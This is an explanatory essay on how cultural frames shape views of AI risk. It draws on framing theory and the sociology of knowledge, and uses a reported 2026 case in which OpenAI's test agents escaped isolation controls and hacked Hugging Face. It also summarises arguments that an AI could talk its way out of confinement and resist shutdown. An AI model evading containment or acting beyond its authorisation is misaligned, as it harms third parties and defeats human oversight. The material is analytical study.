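# How cultural frames shape expert and public views of AI risk, and how other framings can be found

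## What is a frame, and how does it differ from an opinion about AI risk?

A frame is a way of presenting or understanding an issue that defines what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. The idea comes from sociology and psychology and is now widely used in research on news, politics and public opinion. An opinion about AI risk is an answer to a question, such as whether the risk is large or small, urgent or overblown. A frame is the understanding of the issue that makes that question seem the right one to answer, for instance that the danger lies in the machines themselves, in the firms that build them, or in the people who misuse them. Two people who disagree strongly about the risk may therefore share a frame. Surveys mostly record opinions, and frames are harder to observe.

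### From Goffman to Entman

The sociologist Erving Goffman established the word "frame" in social science with his book *Frame Analysis* (1974). He used "strip" to mean any arbitrary slice of the stream of activity. Davis and Gamson (1975), in their reviews of the book, quote him as describing frames as the "principles of organization which govern events", or at least social events, and our involvement in them. More simply, a frame is someone's answer to the question "What is going on here?" Suppose two passers-by see the same strip, in which two men are grappling on the grass in a park. One takes it for a fight and calls the police, while the other takes it for wrestling practice and walks on.

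Goffman's version is suggestive but hard to use. One 1975 reviewer complained that Goffman was sometimes unclear about whether frames organise a person's experience of events or the events themselves. Gamson thought the method too ill-defined to teach to graduate students. According to ReStore's *Debates in Frame Analysis*, a page in a British archive of research-methods material, scholars today cite Goffman mainly for symbolic reasons, and their work has little in common with his.

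What most of them use instead is a definition that Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, published in 1993. To frame, as Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes him, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient (more noticeable) in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the issue. That view has up to four parts, which Entman called the functions of a frame:

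- defining the problem, which means working out what some causal agent is doing and at what cost or benefit, usually by the standard of common cultural values;
- diagnosing the cause, or identifying the forces that create the problem;
- making a moral judgement about those causal agents and their effects;
- proposing a remedy.

A reporter who attributes deaths on a city's roads to careless drivers has defined the problem as bad driving. The causes are then drink, speed and inattention, the blame falls on drivers, and the obvious remedy is more policing. Another reporter who writes about wide, straight streets that encourage speeding can count the same deaths and blame the city's engineers. Neither has to say anything false. Entman also allowed that a text may perform only some of the four functions, and readers often supply the missing ones themselves.

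Between Goffman and Entman, the idea of a frame shifted from something a person sees without choosing it, as when Goffman's passer-by sees a fight, to something a communicator selects. ReStore traces how later media scholars went further, with some treating frames as messages that people pitch on purpose and one suggesting that journalists sometimes circulate them to deceive. As *Prologue--Framing public life* points out, *framing* is both a noun and a verb in this literature, and it covers a process as well as its result. Both senses are needed for AI, because a company's press office may choose a frame with care, while a researcher who has spent ten years among people who all think of AI in one way may never have chosen one.

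### Two kinds of framing effect

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how someone presents an issue. Researchers use the term for two rather different things.

One kind of framing rewords equivalent facts. The standard demonstration is the disease problem, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 percent chose A.

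A second group faced the same choice with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time only 22 percent took the certain option.

If 200 of the 600 live, then 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are the same gamble, and its average result is also 200 survivors, because a third of 600 is 200. Yet support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost. In the abstract of *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, Tversky and Kahneman compared this to the way a thing's appearance changes with the viewer's perspective, and called it a significant concern for the theory of rational choice. They noted that the respondents were students answering brief questionnaires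 in a classroom. The exact percentages therefore should not be applied to other people and other questions, though the inconsistency is hard to explain away.

The other kind of framing effect comes from stressing different aspects of an issue, as the two road-safety reporters did. Entman's definition describes this kind. AURA Lab's *Framing (Framing Theory)*, a university teaching page, similarly describes how communicators emphasize some features of events and leave others in the background, and audiences come to understand the issue in different ways.

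The two kinds of framing differ in whether the people they affect are being inconsistent. Someone who prefers A to B and then D to C has contradicted themselves if C and D are just A and B reworded. Someone who worries more about AI after reading an article on autonomous weapons than after one on medical diagnosis hasn't, because the articles gave them different things to think about, and their response may even be sensible. Emphasis framing also makes experiments harder to interpret, since a researcher who changes the emphasis usually changes the information too, and cannot easily tell which change affected the answers.

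Discussions of AI risk contain both kinds of framing. "A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" and "a 90 percent chance that it does not" are equivalent, so if people responded to them differently, that would be a framing effect like the one in the disease problem. But most of the dispute about AI involves emphasis. For example, a speaker who talks about lost jobs and one who talks about human extinction are describing different risks.

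### The vocabulary of AI risk

A few terms recur in almost every argument about AI risk. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can, though there is no agreed test for it. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. The word has moved from speculative writing into proposed legislation. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban developing and deploying "superintelligent AI", according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

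*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend it to. A misaligned system pursues something else, perhaps very competently. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, but writers often mean the developer's.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, though definitions vary between studies and some count only extinction. *P(doom)*, a half-joking notation borrowed from probability theory, is a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate specifies an event and a deadline. Many estimates don't, so two people who both answer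 "10 percent" may be talking about different catastrophes over different time periods.

### One incident, three descriptions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Journalists, the company and members of the US Senate all accept that much, but they have described it in at least three ways. Entman's four functions are a decent tool for seeing how much the descriptions differ.

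Accounts of the event defined the problem differently. Many journalists presented it as a machine slipping out of its makers' control. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that the agent "went rogue" and "ran amok", and the phrase "rogue AI incident" appears even in a report on the company's own findings, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The headline of OpenAI's first notice (2026) was much drier. It said the two companies were partnering to address a "security incident during model evaluation", a phrase that doesn't mention an attack. A month later, the company's summary of its technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was franker. It said the models had got around controls meant to isolate them, which made the problem a failure of containment. For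 Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, the problem was how the company had behaved during the tests and how much it had since kept from the public.

The framings also suggest different causes. In the "rogue AI" stories, the agent is the subject of nearly every verb, so a reader looking for a cause will find the agent. OpenAI's diagnosis is more complicated than the label "containment failure" suggests. The company blamed misaligned behaviour, some of which its own training had reinforced, and its failure to use in internal tests the safeguards it gives to customers. It also admitted weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings.

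Hawley attributed the incident to a decision by OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he wrote that the company had known of the agents' behaviour and let the evaluations continue. The evidence is mixed. MeriTalk notes that the outside assessment he cited did not determine when the company became aware, but OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen some of the unauthorised activity in late May, although the leaders handling a security response in early July had not grasped its significance. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which dozens of other advocacy groups signed, gives the fullest version of this diagnosis. It argues that the incident arose from OpenAI's decisions because the company had designed the test environment, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards.

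Single words matter most in a frame's moral judgement. "Rogue" already assigns blame, which is odd because no court can fine the thing being blamed. OpenAI conceded that the incident should never have occurred, but it also called the event a "warning shot" for the world, which presents the company as partly to blame and partly a witness. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Senator Richard Blumenthal criticised the company's motive in a separate letter of the same date, which the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) released. He wrote that OpenAI appeared to be putting performance and profit first, knowing that this could harm public safety.

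The last part of a frame is the remedy. News stories often recommend none, but Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a proposal that fits the word "rogue", an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models. An off switch makes sense if the problem is a machine on the loose. OpenAI proposed stronger isolation, closer monitoring, more alignment training and a slower pace where necessary, nearly all of which it would do itself. Hawley demanded documents and answers to 16 questions, and asked who is liable in such cases. Blumenthal wanted mandatory independent audits, and Public Citizen wanted binding law in place of voluntary promises.

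These frames are less distinct in practice. Hawley also wrote of "AI models going rogue" and said that he would look into the existential risk of new AI products, so his letter contains much of the first frame along with the third. When the company replied to him, its spokesperson spoke of the risks of increasingly capable AI "across the industry", as Kapko reported. This was a small reframing, from a question about one firm's conduct to a question about a technology.

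### Wording, frame and background assumption

Hawley's use of "rogue" is a good reason to distinguish between wording, frames and background assumptions. Wording is the choice of terms. A frame is the whole understanding of a problem, its cause, how to judge it and how to remedy it, which the terms help to convey. A background assumption is a deeper premise that a whole discussion relies on and that its participants neither state nor dispute.

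Wording is the easiest level to observe but a poor guide to the others. A program that counted the word "rogue" would group Hawley's letter with the Scientific American story, although he blames the company and the story focuses on the agent. It could also separate similar views that are worded differently. In the same magazine, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked experts whether "rogue" was the right word. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said it was not, because the agent had been given a task and had done it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said it was, provided that the word means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and does not imply malicious goals.

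So the two men hold opposite opinions within the same frame. Both ask how an agent's behaviour relates to its instructions, and both answer by asking what the developer wanted. Woodward could win the argument, and newspapers could stop using the word "rogue", without anyone asking whether the developer's wishes are the right standard.

That standard is a background assumption of their exchange. So is the premise that a private company may run tests like these at all. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, called the testing "totally normal", and the other experts criticized how well OpenAI had isolated and monitored it. Public Citizen and its co-signatories openly questioned this premise a few days later, when they objected to companies running consequential tests without enforceable legal standards. What counts as a background assumption therefore depends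 on who is talking. Related ideas in other fields include Pierre Bourdieu's *doxa*, which is what a group takes for granted so fully that it never debates it, and the FrameWorks Institute's *cultural mindsets*, which are deep patterns of thinking beneath people's opinions.

P(doom) works the same way on a larger scale. Someone who answers 1 percent and someone who answers 50 percent will probably disagree about research funding, regulation and whether to take a job at an AI company. They still agree that what matters is the chance of one enormous event caused by AI. A person who thinks the main danger of AI is a slow concentration of power in a few firms might decline to give a number, which on a survey would look like having no opinion.

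People can also share an opinion but not a frame. Alongside the kill-switch proposal, Reuters reported on a bipartisan House bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Blumenthal wants independent audits too. One supporter may want audits because they think the models are becoming dangerous and need competent inspection, and another because they think the company can't be trusted to report on itself. Both would give the same answer to a poll asking whether they favour mandatory audits.

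## Why are shared assumptions hard to see for the people who share them?

When Alan Woodward and Marius Hobbhahn disagreed over the word "rogue", both accepted the developer's wishes as the standard without question, though nobody had told them to. Scholars in several fields have tried to explain why such assumptions go unquestioned. Some say that an argument draws attention to whatever the two sides dispute. Others point to the training both sides have had, or the kind of society they live in. These explanations suggest different people who might notice what everyone else has missed.

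### How a quarrel hides common ground

The French sociologist Bourdieu (1977) based his account of shared assumptions in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* on fieldwork among the Kabyle, a farming people of northern Algeria. A respectable Kabyle man got up early, worked when his neighbours worked and walked at a measured pace. Villagers mocked anyone who broke this rhythm, but they needed no theory of why it was right, because no one had proposed another. Bourdieu wrote that in such a world "what is essential goes without saying because it comes without saying", and he called this doxa.

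Orthodoxy, unlike doxa, is the approved opinion, and it exists only once someone has voiced a rival opinion, or heterodoxy. Bourdieu drew a diagram in which orthodox and heterodox opinion face each other inside a field of argument, surrounded by doxa. A priest and the heretic he condemns agree about which matters are worth fighting over. Their fight marks out what people can discuss at all, and Bourdieu thought it also hid this effect from everyone, including them.

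Bourdieu expected doxa, the assumptions people take for granted, to come into view when they met another culture or went through a political or economic crisis. One of his stories shows how. Around 1955, a well-known Kabyle mason who had learnt his trade in France finished building a house and went home without eating the meal that custom required the owner to give him. He then asked for 200 old francs in its place, on top of his day's wage of 1,000. People were scandalised because the meal had let both sides treat a paid job as an exchange of gifts, and the mason had put a price on it.

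The villagers had presumably known all along that the meal cost money, which Bourdieu called their best-kept and worst-kept secret. So doxa seems to cover both thoughts that never occur to people and thoughts they have but cannot decently say. At an AI company, one employee may never have wondered whether the company should exist, while another wonders every week but says nothing at work. The two would look the same in a meeting transcript, but an anonymous questionnaire could distinguish them.

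If Bourdieu is right, people can argue fiercely in public about whether AI will kill everyone without noticing the premises they share, and the argument may even be a reason to suspect that they haven't noticed them. They should start to notice these premises after a shock or when outsiders join in, and people who benefit from a premise should defend it once someone has named it. Public Citizen's letter about the Hugging Face incident fits this expectation, since it challenged companies' freedom to run such tests soon after one had gone badly wrong. This is weak evidence, though, because an advocacy group that wants binding law may well have held that view before July. Bourdieu added that a crisis is necessary but not sufficient, because people also need words for their objection and enough standing for others to listen.

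Bourdieu's account is also hard to transfer to AI research. He found near-perfect doxa in what he called ancient societies, where people live in similar conditions and meet no rival way of classifying the world. AI research is a young field whose members come from many countries and often disagree, so we would expect it to have less doxa than a Kabyle village, though probably still some.

### Training in what to see

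The microbiologist Ludwik Fleck, who worked in Lvov, then in Poland, reached a similar conclusion from laboratory work. His 1935 book, *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*, used the history of syphilis to argue that knowing is a group activity. People who regularly exchange ideas form a *thought collective*, which over time develops a *thought style*. Fleck defined this as a readiness for directed perception, together with the problems the group finds interesting, the judgements it finds evident and the methods it trusts.

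Shared assumptions are hard to see mainly because they shape perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, a layperson who tries to describe the view through a microscope will produce a long report full of accidental details. A trained bacteriologist sees the bacterium at once, without working it out from spots and lines, because her teachers showed her many examples of what it is and isn't until the form became visible to her. Fleck wrote in a later essay that "we see with the eyes of the collective body". She cannot easily notice her assumptions because they now feel like part of seeing. Fleck thought the individual in a collective was never, or hardly ever, conscious of the collective's thought style.

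The order in which people learn a science makes this worse. Newcomers usually begin with popular books, which leave out the many hedges in journal articles, so that "as we tried to prove" becomes "as science has proven". They then read textbooks, which are also dogmatic, and read research papers, which express more uncertainty, last. By then they have learned the field's conclusions as discoveries, without seeing that people chose the terms.

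Fleck separated the *active* elements of knowledge, which a collective brings to its work, from the *passive* elements, which follow from the active ones regardless of what anyone wants. If chemists set the atomic weight of oxygen at 16 by convention, the weight of hydrogen has to come out at 1.008, because they can't choose the ratio between the two. Something similar happens when researchers define an AI catastrophe as human extinction and ask experts how probable it is. The researchers can't choose the answers, so the results feel like plain facts about expert opinion, and it's easy to forget that somebody chose the definition.

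A definition can also rule out evidence against it. Some nineteenth-century doctors defined syphilis as a disease that mercury treats. When mercury failed, they could conclude that the patient had never had syphilis. Doctors who defined it as a "carnal scourge", a category that included gonorrhoea, concluded from the same case that mercury sometimes makes the scourge worse.

Fleck's account suggests that people's assumptions about AI should depend more on their training than on their opinions. An alignment researcher reading the log of an agent that has left its test environment might immediately see a misaligned goal, while a labour lawyer might see an employer who failed to supervise. Two alignment researchers who disagree about how dangerous the agent is would both still see the goal. On this view, the epistemic culture of AI safety (the practices by which that community decides what counts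 as knowledge) is partly a training in what to see, and newcomers and people with a second training are best placed to notice its assumptions. But Fleck thought that people with a second training often miss such assumptions too, because most people belong to several thought collectives that are usually distant from each other. A physicist who goes to church, for example, rarely has to reconcile the two.

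Fleck's evidence is weaker than his vivid examples make it seem. It consists of episodes from medical history, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one scholar, Eva Hedfors, has questioned how well he knew that history. His suggestion that research on tuberculosis lagged because people found the disease romantic is controversial. His own case also counts slightly against his claim that people are hardly ever conscious of their own thought style, since he was a working microbiologist who described the thought style of microbiologists. Running a private laboratory and staying outside university circles may have helped him see it.

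### The dangers that a way of life selects

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas, an anthropologist, and Wildavsky, a political scientist, asked why a group fears one thing and ignores another, a question Bourdieu and Fleck say little about. They began from the fact that nobody can attend to every danger, so people must have some way of choosing. One of their examples, retold in a New York Review of Books review, is a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out only three of their many dangers for worry and action.

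Their answer was that people focus on dangers when doing so helps preserve their form of society. If a group believes that breaking its rules brings disaster on the innocent, it has a reason to punish rule-breakers. Likewise, a group will be slow to see harm in the activities it depends on. So a dispute about risk is partly a dispute about what the ideal society looks like, even when both sides discuss only measurements such as parts per million.

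Douglas described forms of society along two dimensions. *Group* is the degree to which people depend on one another. People in a weak-group society compete and fend for themselves, while people in a strong-group society do many things together and value solidarity. *Grid* is the degree to which rank and category determine what a person may do. In a high-grid society, roles depend on sex, age, descent or office, while in a low-grid society anyone may take any role. Combining weak or strong group with low or high grid gives four ways of life. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote mainly about pollution and nuclear power, so the last column of this table is an extrapolation.

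| Way of life | Grid | Group | Dangers it plays up or down | What one might expect about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High | Strong | Plays down industrial dangers, which reflect badly on the people in charge; fears deviance and disorder | Fear of AI in the hands of criminals; trust in official experts |
| Individualism | Low | Weak | Plays down industrial dangers, because admitting them invites limits on commerce | Fear that regulation will stifle AI |
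| Egalitarianism | Low | Strong | Plays up the dangers of industry and commerce, which it blames for inequality | Fear of biased systems and of power in a few firms |
| Fatalism | High | Weak | Sees little point in trying to reduce any risk | Expectation of harm that no law will prevent |

The theory fits some AI dangers better than others. In the 1970s the people warning about industrial pollution were mostly critics of industry, so defenders of established authority could be expected to dismiss the warnings. Warnings that AI could kill everyone come partly from senior people at AI companies, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. A hierarchist might dismiss the warning because it threatens an important industry, or accept it because important people gave it, and the theory's grid and group dimensions don't predict which.

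*Risk and Culture* (2016), a handbook chapter that borrows the book's title, takes the cultural view much further. It argues that all risk is perceived, because risk concerns the future and the future exists only in the imagination. The future does exist only in the imagination, but that proves little about the dangers themselves, since whether a bridge will hold doesn't depend on how people perceive it.

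### Measuring worldviews

Testing any of this requires a way to find out which way of life a person favours. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, made the first attempt, using surveys of residents of San Francisco and Oakland. He built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later added one for fatalism. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, describes two faults in this approach. Later researchers often found that answers to questions on the same scale correlated poorly with each other. And because the scales were separate, a person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory makes no definite prediction about what such a person will fear.

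Kahan, a law professor at Yale, replaced the four scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, so each person has a single position on a map. The items ask about society in general. For example, people say how far they agree that the government interferes too much in everyday life, or that society would be better off if wealth were distributed more equally. In American samples, the short six-item versions had reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.76 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency where 1 is perfect and researchers commonly want at least 0.70.

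Kahan changed the theory as well as the questionnaire. He dropped fatalism because he had never understood how it could be a group's way of life. He replaced it, in the high-grid, weak-group corner, with someone like the cowboy in a cigarette advertisement, who resents the government but runs a strict household. Such a man might worry little about global warming but a good deal about social deviance. Kahan also dropped the original explanation that people hold beliefs about risk because those beliefs sustain their way of life. He thought ordinary psychological processes could explain these beliefs without treating a society's needs as the cause of what its members think.

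Other cultural theorists doubt that worldviews belong to individuals. Steve Rayner suggested that they belong to institutions, and that people adopt an institution's outlook when they enter it and drop it when they leave. If he is right, a researcher who moves from a university to an AI company should soon find different dangers obvious. But if worldviews belong to individuals, as Kahan holds, she will mostly keep her old worries, and may have chosen the company because it suited them. Comparing people at the two workplaces can't show who is right, because people choose where they work. Kahan proposed moving people between institutions at random, which no one had yet done when he wrote.

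The best-known empirical critic is Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist. His main objection is that worldviews explain only a small part of the variance in risk perception, meaning the spread of people's answers about how risky things are. The share of variance that one measure explains in another is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.3, which many social scientists would consider a good result, explains only 9 percent.

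Poor scales can account for some of Sjöberg's result, because they make a real relationship look smaller than it is. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose worldview and fear of some hazard truly correlate at 0.5, so that worldview explains 25 percent of the variance. If the worldview scale has a reliability of 0.5 and the fear question 0.8, the observed correlation falls to about 0.32, and worldview appears to explain 10 percent. A scale as reliable as Kahan's better one would raise that to about 17 percent. But if worldview truly explained very little, it would still explain very little after correcting for unreliable scales.

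Sjöberg also found that Dake's scales did not predict risk perceptions as they should when researchers translated them for use in other countries. Kahan admits that his own scales would probably do no better. He sees no reason why a remark about "welfare cheats" should mean the same to a Swede or a Brazilian as to an American, and thinks researchers should write new items for each place. This is sensible, but it means a defender of the theory can always blame the items when a scale fails abroad.

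An assumption that everyone in a sample shares explains none of the variance in their answers, because it does not vary. Even if cultural theory is entirely correct, it explains only why people within a society fear different things. It might explain why an egalitarian and an individualist disagree about AI companies, but no regression on their answers would detect a belief they share.

### A test on American attitudes to AI

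*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) reports evidence for cultural theory from a Pew Research Center survey of American adults conducted in August 2024. The analysis included the 5,255 people who had answered all nine of the AI questions it used. Six of these asked how concerned people were about particular harms, such as biased decisions, impersonation and lost jobs. The other three asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions and whether regulation went far enough.

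The method, latent class analysis, assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. An algorithm estimates the size of each group and how likely its members are to give each answer, then adjusts both until the model fits the data as closely as it can. Rafe and colleagues settled on four groups, which they called Concerned Pragmatists (42.8 percent), Extreme Alarm (29.1 percent), Moderate Skeptics (17.5 percent) and AI Ambivalent (10.6 percent).

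Rafe and colleagues then compared how the groups rated bad driving where they lived. The people most worried about AI also tended to rate speeding, drunk driving and the other road hazards as more serious problems. On a scale where 1 meant a major problem and 3 meant none, the Extreme Alarm group averaged 1.35 for aggressive driving and the Moderate Skeptics averaged 1.61. The researchers took this as evidence that underlying worldviews shape how people see both AI and the roads.

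The survey did not measure worldviews. It had no questions like Kahan's, and the groups were based entirely on attitudes to AI. Political ideology, party and demographic characteristics barely predicted which group a person belonged to. The model's pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much these predictors improve on guessing from the size of each group, was 0.025. The political results were also mixed. More conservative respondents were slightly less likely to be in the Extreme Alarm group, but Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be in it. So the worldviews are inferred from the fact that worries about AI and about driving rose together.

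That pattern has more ordinary explanations. Some people worry more than others about nearly everything. Some also favour the ends of a scale, and anyone who ticks "extremely concerned" six times in a row may well tick "major problem" six times too. The study gives a hint of this. Its model assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within each group, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions broke that assumption, which Rafe and colleagues attribute partly to questions sharing a response format. The four groups also look rather like levels of a single trait. Moderate Skeptics mostly answered "somewhat concerned", Concerned Pragmatists "very concerned" and Extreme Alarm "extremely concerned".

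A general rise in worry also fits poorly with Douglas and Wildavsky's prediction that a way of life would highlight some dangers and shut out others. The cowboy, for example, fears disorder and dismisses climate change. Cultural theory would gain support if some people feared biased algorithms but not AI-assisted crime, others feared the reverse, and their positions on grid and group predicted who feared which. Adding Kahan's 12 short items to the next Pew survey on AI would be an inexpensive way to look for this pattern.

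### Why some agreement is unavoidable

Two philosophers gave reasons to think that finding an assumption everyone in an argument shares can't be a criticism of those people, at least not by itself.

In his last notebooks, published as *On Certainty* (1969), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that people can doubt some things only if they take others for granted. A chemist who suspects that a reading is wrong can check it only because she doesn't also suspect that her instruments vanish whenever she leaves the room. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to hinges, which must stay in place for a door to turn. People usually absorb them while learning other things rather than as separate lessons, which also makes them harder to notice. He thought some of them could change, and compared them to a riverbed, which guides the water but which the water slowly moves.

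In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argued against the idea that groups of people might have wholly different systems of concepts. To discover such a group, we'd have to recognise that they had a language and held beliefs, yet be unable to translate what they said. But to work out what people's words mean, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true by our own standards. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word differently from you. You can tell which only by assuming that he sees the water, the masts and the sails much as you do. If you found no agreement at all, you'd have no grounds for thinking that the noises he makes mean anything, let alone that they express a different conceptual scheme.

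Davidson's argument counts against Fleck's more extreme statements. Fleck called thought styles incommensurable, so a statement that is true in one may be meaningless in another. Yet he explained the "carnal scourge" to twentieth-century readers well enough for them to see why its believers reasoned as they did. The argument does not count against the milder claim that training makes some things obvious and others hard to notice.

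Wittgenstein and Davidson had different aims, but each gives a reason to expect that people who disagree about AI share a vast number of beliefs, such as that computers exist, that electricity costs money and that dead people don't come back to life. It would be silly to call all of these beliefs a frame. It is more useful to ask which of them are optional, meaning that people could give them up and still have an intelligible argument about AI.

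### How to tell whether an assumption is really there

People distrust claims about hidden assumptions, partly with good reason. If I say that you hold an assumption, I can treat your agreement as confirmation and dismiss your denial by saying the assumption lies too deep for you to see. Gheorghiu, in a master's thesis at Central European University, accuses Bourdieu of circular reasoning about how doxa works, and argues that Bourdieu himself took for granted that conflict drives social life.

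A claim of this kind needs some way to fail. The following test is this reference's own device and does not come from any of the authors above. An assumption counts as a shared and optional one only if it meets all three conditions:

1. No participant in the debate disputes it.
2. Denying it would change the question under debate, and not just the answer.
3. Informed people elsewhere do deny it.

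Chris Stokel-Walker's interviews with experts about the Hugging Face incident allow a small trial of these conditions. One assumption the experts may share is that a company is free to run tests like OpenAI's without a regulator's permission. None of the quoted experts disputed it. Denying it would change the question from how well the company contained its agents to who should have authorised the test. Public Citizen's letter meets the third condition, since it shows informed dissent. The assumption therefore meets the conditions, but the evidence is thin because a journalist chose the experts, the questions and the quotations.

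Other candidates fail at least one condition. "The agent went rogue" fails the first because Woodward disputed it. The claim that the agents ran on computers meets the first but fails the third, because no informed person anywhere denies it. An assumption about the exact date of the break-in would probably fail the second, because everyone would still be arguing about the same thing after the date was corrected.

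Whether an assumption counts as shared depends on who counts as a participant. An analyst who wants a particular result could exclude anyone who objects to the assumption by ruling that they were never part of the debate. The analyst can prevent this by fixing the list of people or documents before looking, and dropping the claim that the assumption is shared if the objection appears among them. "Informed" also needs a careful definition, because otherwise one crank's rejection would be enough to class any fact as an optional assumption. A reasonable standard is that the people elsewhere know the main facts the participants rely on and still reject the assumption.

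People may also leave an assumption unmentioned because they reject it and see no use in saying so. The surest way to find out is to ask them, and anyone who rejects it would be evidence against the claim that the group shares it. The test will miss any optional assumption that every informed person on earth happens to share, because nobody would be left to deny it. This limit comes from making a claim that evidence can refute. An assumption that passes the test may still be true. Companies, for example, may be right to run dangerous tests without asking permission, but they would have to argue for it.

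## How did experts come to think of AI risk in the terms they now use?

Few experts on AI risk worked out its terms for themselves. Most learnt words such as *alignment* and *superintelligence* from earlier writers, along with the underlying idea that people may lose control of a machine cleverer than they are. That idea is older than any company now building AI, and much older than the forums, funders and training programmes through which many researchers now come across it.

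### From Good to the AI safety field

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that "the catastrophe […] of the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines became more capable. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described how it might happen. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He said little about how to meet that condition, and he opened his paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building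 such a machine soon.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the condition look much harder to meet. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and argued that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely give them helpful advice that also made escape possible.

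The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the worry into a research problem. In a 2003 thought experiment, he described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and that uses up everything within reach, including people, to make more. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the two general premises behind the story: that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off.

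By then the idea had most of the elements Entman looked for in a frame. The problem was a machine pursuing the wrong goal, the cause was that its makers had specified the goal badly, and the remedy was research into specifying it well. The idea carried little moral judgement, since nobody in the paperclip story means harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. It first aimed to speed up the development of AI, and turned to the danger of badly specified goals only some years later. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre for work on the problem at Berkeley in 2016. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls the resulting field *AI existential safety*. It defines the field's aim as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral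 significance, so applying the definition requires a judgment about how bad extinction is.

### Where newcomers learn the terms

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues examined the AI safety field in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024). In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into a small, close-knit community through his FTX Future Fund. The researchers started from that fund. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as an ethnography covering forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

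Their central claim, in an abstract that Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP) published for a talk by Ahmed, is that several overlapping communities have merged into one. These communities include people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and in longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. The researchers supported this claim by examining four places where the merged community recruits people and produces knowledge. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read the study as showing that the field's institutions favour some risks and methods and marginalise others.

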